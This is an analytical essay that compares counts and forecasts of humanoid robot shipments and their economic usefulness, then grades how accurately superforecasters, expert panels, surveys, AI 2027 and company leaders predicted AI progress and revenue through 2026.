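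The IFR counts only humanoids that are taller than 140 cm and intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The height limit alone excludes many popular machines, such as the G1 from Unitree, one of the two largest makers, which is about 130 cm tall. The IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, and it doesn't scale up its sample of 238 service-robot suppliers to estimate the whole industry.

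Similar choices probably explain much of the gap between 19,100 and 40,000, though the counters haven't set out their rules side by side. A count that includes small robots for schools, shows and hobbyists will be much higher than one limited to full-size machines. One counter may include robots in a distributor's warehouse, while another counts only those sold to customers. The two highest figures also come from Chinese industry bodies, whose members benefit if the market looks large.

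Humanoids remain a small part of robotics on any of these counts. Companies installed around 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. The IFR's 7,000 humanoids equal 1.3% of the industrial robots and 2.8% of the service robots. Makers sold more surgical robots, at 8,400. If the committee's figure is right, humanoids were selling at a rate of about 82,000 a year in early 2026, which is 15% of the number of industrial robots installed in 2024.

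### Who buys them and what they do

Comparisons by number of machines overstate the economic role of humanoids, because many of them do no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many buyers in 2025 were research institutions, or companies that used the robots to generate data for AI models. Carmakers are important early customers, but their pilots involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". The IFR says most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

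The Chinese committee's report is much more optimistic. It says the industry has moved past small trials into routine deployment, and cites the 40,000 shipments as evidence. But that figure doesn't show this, because it counts robots in research laboratories the same as those on production lines. Tao and Zhang do describe some real jobs. A robot called Tien Kung 3.0 inspects high-voltage electrical cabinets, and a representative of its maker, X-Humanoid, said it already had installations in several provinces. Without figures for hours worked or faults found, it is hard to know how useful the robots are.

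Figure AI, an American maker, published more detailed results in November 2025. It reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. That is about 72 parts an hour, or a set of three every 150 seconds. The job required a set every 84 seconds, so the robots either missed that pace or spent a lot of time waiting for the rest of the line. The running time equals about seven months of work for one full-time employee, all on one narrow task.

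Specialised robots often have a clearer benefit. Robot++, another Chinese company, makes machines that cling to steel tanks with magnets while they grind and inspect the welds. One of its engineers told Tao and Zhang that workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical tank, while the robots need four days and no scaffolding. The comparison is the company's own, but it gives the time the same job takes with and without the robot, which buyers of humanoids rarely get to see.

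### Shipments beat forecasts, but useful work did not

Banks have had to raise some of their shipment forecasts. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000. The original forecast was clearly too low. Chinese makers had passed it by the end of June, by the committee's count. If 97% of Counterpoint's 22,000 were also Chinese, they had already reached more than three quarters of it.

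Bank of America forecasts that 90,000 humanoid robots will ship worldwide in 2026. Whether that turns out too high may depend on whose count is used. To reach that number, makers would have to ship about 49,000 robots in the second half of the year by the committee's count. By Counterpoint's count, they would have to ship about 68,000, three times as many as in the first half.

Forecasters underestimated humanoid shipments, which were still low, but Musk overestimated Tesla's. His forecasts of useful work were further off, and other executives have made similar mistakes. Brooks lists a dozen things one would have to accept to believe humanoid companies' promises, including that their robots would spread much faster than mobile phones or the internet did. He cites one chief executive who expected humanoids to be in 10% of American homes by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Bank of America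 expects worldwide shipments for all purposes to reach 1.2 million in 2030, which implies growth of about 91% a year and a total of about 2.4 million robots from 2026 to 2030.

Shipments can rise before robots become useful, because developers need robots to practise with, universities need them for research, and trade shows can use them as dancing exhibits. These uses may support tens of thousands of sales, but hardly millions, so the larger forecasts depend on robots doing useful work. Morgan Stanley forecasts a $5 trillion market in 2050, with perhaps a billion humanoids in use (Fortune (2025)). If each robot lasts ten years and Bank of America is right about 2030, reaching a billion would require sales to grow by about 31% a year from 2030 to 2050, to roughly 250 million a year. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for any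 complex technology.

### Why useful work is hard

#### Hands and wear

Tesla's engineers say the hand is one of the hardest parts of Optimus to build. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant use, and unlike human skin they can't heal. Small custom gears inside the hand also have reliability problems, according to Lambert. Tesla is developing a touch-sensing glove that workers can replace when it wears out, instead of building the sensors into the hand.

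Musk said Tesla still had to make sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. The cost of a robot's work shows why this matters so much. Ignoring electricity and repairs, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is

C = (P/L + w/n)/s

where P is the robot's price, L is the number of hours it lasts, w is the hourly wage of a remote operator, n is the number of robots each operator looks after, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person's. The table assumes a price of $25,000 and a wage of $20.

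| Robot lasts | Robots per operator | Speed relative to a person | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours (a month at 20 hours a day) | 10 | Half | $87 |
| 5,000 hours | 1 | Half | $50 |
| 5,000 hours | 10 | Half | $14 |
| 5,000 hours | 10 | Equal | $7 |

If a factory pays its workers $30 an hour, the robot saves money only in the last two cases. A cheap robot is still expensive to use if it breaks quickly or needs an operator's full attention. This is probably what the IFR means when it says that humanoids lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

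Robots can last for years. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded, sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body between 2012 and 2018. One in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when it stopped work in late 2025. But it had no legs, and its job didn't require human-like hands.

#### Safety near people

Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors in an emergency. Cutting power to a walking humanoid may make it fall on whoever is nearby. The arms of Rethink's robots could also drop onto a person when the power went off, until its engineers added a circuit that used the motors as brakes. But brakes alone won't keep a two-legged robot upright, because it has to keep moving its legs to balance.

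Making a robot smaller makes its falls less dangerous. If a robot keeps its proportions, its weight rises with the cube of its height, and the energy of a fall rises with the fourth power, because a taller robot is heavier and has further to fall. A robot half as tall hits the ground with a sixteenth of the energy. But a small, light robot can't carry much or help an old person out of bed, which is one of the main jobs that companies propose for humanoids. Wheels solve much of the balance problem in factories, but they don't solve it on stairs.

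#### Training data

Tesla's cars collect driving data while their owners use them, but no customers use Optimus. Musk therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". According to 胡, the robots first train on data from people and then improve through trial and error in simulation and in the real world. At several hundred robots a week, building the first 10,000 would take roughly five to eight months.

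If 10,000 robots each practised for 20 hours a day, the Academy would record 200,000 hours of practice daily. Tesla already had hundreds of thousands of hours of training data by September, but its robots could still take days to learn a basic task, according to Tangermann. The Academy should help quickly if the problem is simply a lack of data, but more data may not help much if the robots are learning from the wrong kind.

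### Brooks's forecast for 2036

Brooks thinks it is the wrong kind. In 2025 he predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless they use new types of mechanical systems. He has been building humanoids since 1992 and knows the difficulties well, but he also has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

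Brooks's main argument concerns touch. A person can take keys out of a pocket without seeing them, or hold several small objects while moving one of them with the fingers. Both depend on feeling forces and reacting to them. Brooks argues that companies train robots mostly on what tasks look like, and so treat a robot like a video game character, with no weight and nothing pushing back. He also suspects that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but admits that this part of his argument may be wrong.

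The best evidence against him comes from robots that learn to control their movements from examples and practice. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, presented a model that enabled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That November it reported that robots running a later model, which also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Practice had more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed on some of the hardest tasks. Clothes are soft and rarely lie the same way twice, so a memorised routine is unlikely to explain the laundry result.

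These results weaken Brooks's claim about learning more than his claim about hands. The robots used simple two-fingered grippers, which can fold a shirt but can't find keys in a pocket. Brooks expects specialised grippers to do well and points out that suction grippers have already improved. Robots with these grippers could be valuable even if he is right about human-like hands, because many jobs don't require them.

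The forecast will also be hard to grade. Brooks says the dexterity of deployed robots may "improve markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic, and he hasn't named a task that would prove him wrong. A fair test might be whether robots on general sale can do a standard set of household tasks with their hands, including some by touch alone, at half a person's speed. Success would refute him, but if the robots failed only the tasks done by touch, the result would be debatable.

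He also predicted that companies would replace the legs with wheels and the hands with grippers but keep calling their products humanoid, which already looks right. The IFR's definition doesn't require legs. Forecasts that give only a number of "humanoids" may therefore come true because the word covers more machines than it used to, just as "self-driving" came to include cars with remote helpers.

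### What would have to happen in 2027

Tesla can hardly make Altman's 2027 forecast come true, even if Musk meets every date. Outside deliveries would start around the end of the year, and 易 reports that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. Optimus could still save Tesla money in its own factories, but Musk doesn't expect to solve its AI and reliability problems until around the end of the year. The forecast therefore depends mostly on other makers, especially Agibot and Unitree, which together had about three quarters of the market in the first half of 2026.

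The criteria proposed earlier for a general-purpose robot give an idea of how much they would have to achieve:

- For deployment, customers would need 100,000 robots in daily work by the end of 2027, not counting pilots. On Bank of America's path, makers would ship about 262,000 humanoids in 2026 and 2027 combined, so nearly four in ten would have to be doing regular work.
- Sales and rentals would have to reach $10 billion a year, without counting research laboratories. If makers ship about 172,000 robots in 2027, that requires an average of $58,000 per robot even if no laboratory buys any. Low prices help to sell robots but make this target harder to reach.
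- For capability, a robot would have to work a full shift at an unfamiliar site without teleoperation. This is the most achievable of the five, because one good model would be enough.
- For productivity, sites with robots would have to make the same goods at least 10% more cheaply, including supervision and repairs. The robots would need to be both durable and mostly independent, as in the last two rows of the cost table.
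- An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth in the United States is worth about $30 billion a year. If each robot saved its owner $30,000 a year, American businesses would have to put a million of them to work within a year, so this won't happen in 2027.

Altman's use of the word "curiosity" suggests that he meant newer machines. The forecast would be much easier to meet if it covered transport and logistics robots. Makers sold 117,500 of those in 2025, 21% more than in 2024.

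Repeat orders would be better evidence than shipments that humanoids save their buyers money. A carmaker that has tested 20 robots and then buys 2,000 has probably found that they do. To put 100,000 robots into daily work, 50 customers would have to order 2,000 each, early enough for the robots to be working by December 2027.

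## Which forecasters came closest

Musk's forecasts about robots were years too early, but most forecasts of AI's test scores over the same period were too low. Reviews that compare groups of forecasters seem to conflict. In October 2026 Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Two months earlier, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades famous predictions, had found that only one of the five forecasts it could settle had come true.

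### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI achieved.

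| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But the four outcomes are closely related, and one wrong belief about the speed of AI progress would have led to bad forecasts on all of them, so the scores are closer to evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

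The experts' lead on AI may not mean that they understood it better. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

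Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

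### LEAP's record so far

LEAP, the institute's current panel, has 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions relate more closely to Altman's timetable, and several already have results. Most of the results below come from Todd, who is a panellist.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Below 32% at the end of 2026, for most panellists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
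| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts' median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | About 4% at the end of 2025, for most panellists | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion at the end of 2026, according to superforecasters | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

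The programming result is a little less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the panellists answered in late 2025. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when the record is the best result from many models. However, luck is a poor explanation for a score of 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

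The time horizon forecasts show more clearly what went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate, but the horizon had recently been growing about twice as fast. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

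Panellists' longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028, though even a seven-month doubling time would produce one by autumn 2027. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters also raised their forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040 more than experts did, by an average of 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20.

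The panel did better on AI use at work. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The share has risen from about 4% in late 2024 to 5.7%, which is somewhat faster than the growth of about 26% a year now needed to reach 18%.

Wording can distort a panel's results too. One early LEAP question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than what they thought would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and the choice of whom to ask as common weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, may help separate real learning from noise.

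### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasts of test scores were more accurate in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. They were not typical, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasters' median predictions with the results at the end of 2025. The predictions were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), seven points too high for a test of fixing software faults, 13 points too low for a test of computer use, and 20 points too low for a test of cybersecurity. Most LEAP panellists, who answered months after these forecasters, expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of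 2026 than the forecasters had predicted for the end of 2025.

The group's accuracy doesn't seem to have come from extreme views. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The story contains many numerical predictions, so the group could later measure how closely events were following it.

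Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, do this with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace = time the change took in the story / time it took in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, which was about a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

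In February 2026, the authors put the overall pace at about 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They chose the method that gave the lowest figure, which counts in their favour as graders. In July, after five more months of evidence, they raised the figure to about 75%, so the choice of averaging method had made as much difference as the new evidence.

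It is hard to establish what *AI 2027* forecast for the time horizon, because a graph published with it contained an error. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the forecast pace when measured against the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times when measured against a central curve from the authors' model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% in August, but they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was a clear miss. The story predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by then, and the best real score was 74.5%. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it makes the figure less useful as a grade for the original forecast.

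According to the same update, the biggest error was the forecast of public concern about AI. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem had barely moved, though the authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader replied that their impression of growing concern came from talking to people who already cared about AI. The story's section on China in mid-2026 also looks wrong, because the government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects.

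Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explained that Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and other members' medians were later. It suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario. A pace of 75% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the authors' best guesses were too optimistic.

#### The November update

On one important measure, how much AI speeds up progress, events are now ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's report on Anthropic and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI 2027* predicted that speedup five months later.

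In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, a Brier score of at least 0.92. All its members now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

That is a big change to base mainly on one report about one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At 1.3 times, with AI still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by only 24%, and events would still be behind the story.

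### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo had used the same method in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, to write "What 2026 Looks Like". He built this year-by-year story by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. In early 2026 he went over it with Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

The essay got a lot right. It predicted that companies would turn text predictors into chatbots, have the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and combine them into teams that check each other's work, which is roughly how AI agents developed. It predicted that AI revenue would cover the cost of training in 2023. It also predicted the American restrictions on selling chips to China, though it put them in 2024 instead of 2022. It forecast hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users for 2026, which was too low, and no GDP growth from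 AI, which still looks right.

Its worst miss was the political forecast that a flood of AI propaganda would divide the internet between rival camps, each with its own technology. Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he says nobody has good data on how much influence automated accounts have. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He thought agents would learn by playing games such as *Diplomacy*, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. He told Collier that he had been right to predict that there would be no self-driving cars, but Waymo's driverless taxis make that doubtful.

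This is an impressive record, but it is hard to turn into a score. If a story makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1% (0.8^20), so a fair grader has to count the claims that came true. That count can depend on how the grader divides the story into claims. Kokotajlo also helped grade his own essay. And people may be rereading it in 2026, rather than one of the many others from 2021, because it turned out well.

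### Forecasts of revenue

Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated what AI companies would earn.

| Forecast of annualised revenue | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
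| LEAP superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $108 billion in the third quarter |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably much lower |

Epoch AI examined why the survey was so far off. The survey's organisers had given respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but by the end of 2024 the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains only a small part of the error.

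The two companies count sales through partners differently, which also affects the newer comparisons. If OpenAI's method cut Anthropic's revenue in the same proportion as it cut OpenAI's September figure (50/70), Anthropic's $65 billion would become $46 billion, still well above the $38 billion in *AI 2027*. But their combined revenue in the third quarter would be about $89 billion, almost exactly what superforecasters expected for the end of the year.

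A grade can also go out of date quickly. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays of the same name, judged AI revenue to be well behind the roughly $100 billion he had sketched. By July, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). His figure was then about right for the two companies combined, but too high for either alone.

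### Why Todd and AI Forecast Ledger disagree

Todd mainly compares forecasts of test scores, mathematical results and revenue. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", most of which are about AI replacing people or matching them in general. Most of the conflict between their verdicts disappears when the verdicts are sorted by subject.

| Subject | Todd's verdict | AI Forecast Ledger's verdict |
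|---|---|---|
| Tests and competitions | Nearly everyone was too slow | Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: true |
| Work | No large effect on employment or GDP yet, as most forecasters expected | Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on 90% of code, Altman on agents joining the workforce: all missed |
| General ability | Company leaders were slightly too optimistic | Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025: missed |

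The Ledger's one success is the Olympiad result, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Both reviews therefore show AI doing better at tests than most people expected and changing work less than the most famous forecasts claimed. The Ledger's success rate of one in five means little by itself, because even if half of all such forecasts came true, a sample of five would contain at most one success about 19% of the time.

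#### Which forecasts come due first

Timing also biases a list like the Ledger's. Suppose 100 people forecast the year of an event, with ten choosing each year from 2025 to 2034, and it happens in 2030. At the end of 2026, 20 forecasts have come due and all have failed, although the group's median is almost exactly right. The forecasts with the earliest dates are graded first, and they come from the most optimistic people. The Ledger also lists a forecast by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human-level AI is about a decade away, but it can't count against pessimists until much later.

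Todd's review has the opposite bias because he wrote it before every forecast could be checked. If someone forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and AI reaches 94% in September, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. When Todd wrote, the panel's low forecasts for mathematics had already failed, while his own revenue forecast of $225 billion was still unresolved.

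#### Criteria and graders

AI Forecast Ledger publishes its criteria, and two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdicts. Their checks can catch a misread source but not a badly chosen measure, such as the Ledger's use of headcount to grade Hinton. The Ledger also changes which forecasts it grades. In August the list had 12 entries, including one about agents earning revenue. The September edition had 11, none of them about revenue.

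Todd had taken a side in the debate he was grading, arguing in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he openly counted two of his five LEAP forecasts as clear misses, both of which predicted slower progress than occurred. He judged the other three to be within his stated ranges. He says he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024 because he was unsure whether the faster progress would last.

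His six-to-18-month rule for company leaders is generous, because it allows them to be wrong by a factor of three. It also fits software best. In late 2026, about six years after Musk's deadline, Tesla was still far short of a million robotaxis. Company leaders and expert panellists seldom answer the same questions, so ranking the leaders ahead requires some judgment.

### Capability and economic effects

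Understanding AI's capabilities does not seem to be enough to predict its economic effects, since the groups that did well on one did not necessarily do well on the other.

| Forecasters | Capability | Revenue | Wider effects by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow | Somewhat too low | Right to expect little change in GDP |
| People in the 2025 survey | About right | About half the true figure | Expected three times as much public concern as there was |
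| Authors of *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast in most areas | Too low | Expected too much public concern |
| Kokotajlo in 2021 | Mostly right | Right about 2023 | Right about GDP, probably wrong about propaganda |
| Altman and Amodei | Close on coding and discovery | Not graded | Too early on agents changing most companies |

There is no clear link between forecasters' accuracy about AI capability and their accuracy about its economic effects. Superforecasters were the least accurate about capability but did well on GDP, while Altman and Amodei understood coding agents well but expected other companies to benefit sooner than they did. Only Kokotajlo's essay did well on both, and its grade depends more on who assigns it than any other forecaster's does. With only five overlapping groups, a moderate link can't be ruled out.

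The superforecasters' success in forecasting GDP may not show much skill either, because predicting little change is the default and has been right about most technologies over most short periods. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the same rule. It would fail badly in the first year that AI noticeably sped up growth, and these forecasters have given little sign that they would anticipate that year.

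Revenue figures don't clearly support either the optimists or the sceptics. Epoch AI cites Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Customers spent about twice as much as a group of optimists had forecast, which is evidence against the second half of the remark, though revenue can grow faster than usefulness for a while.

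A better test would compare the same people's answers to both kinds of question. The 2022 tournament will make that possible in 2030, when its next questions come due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.
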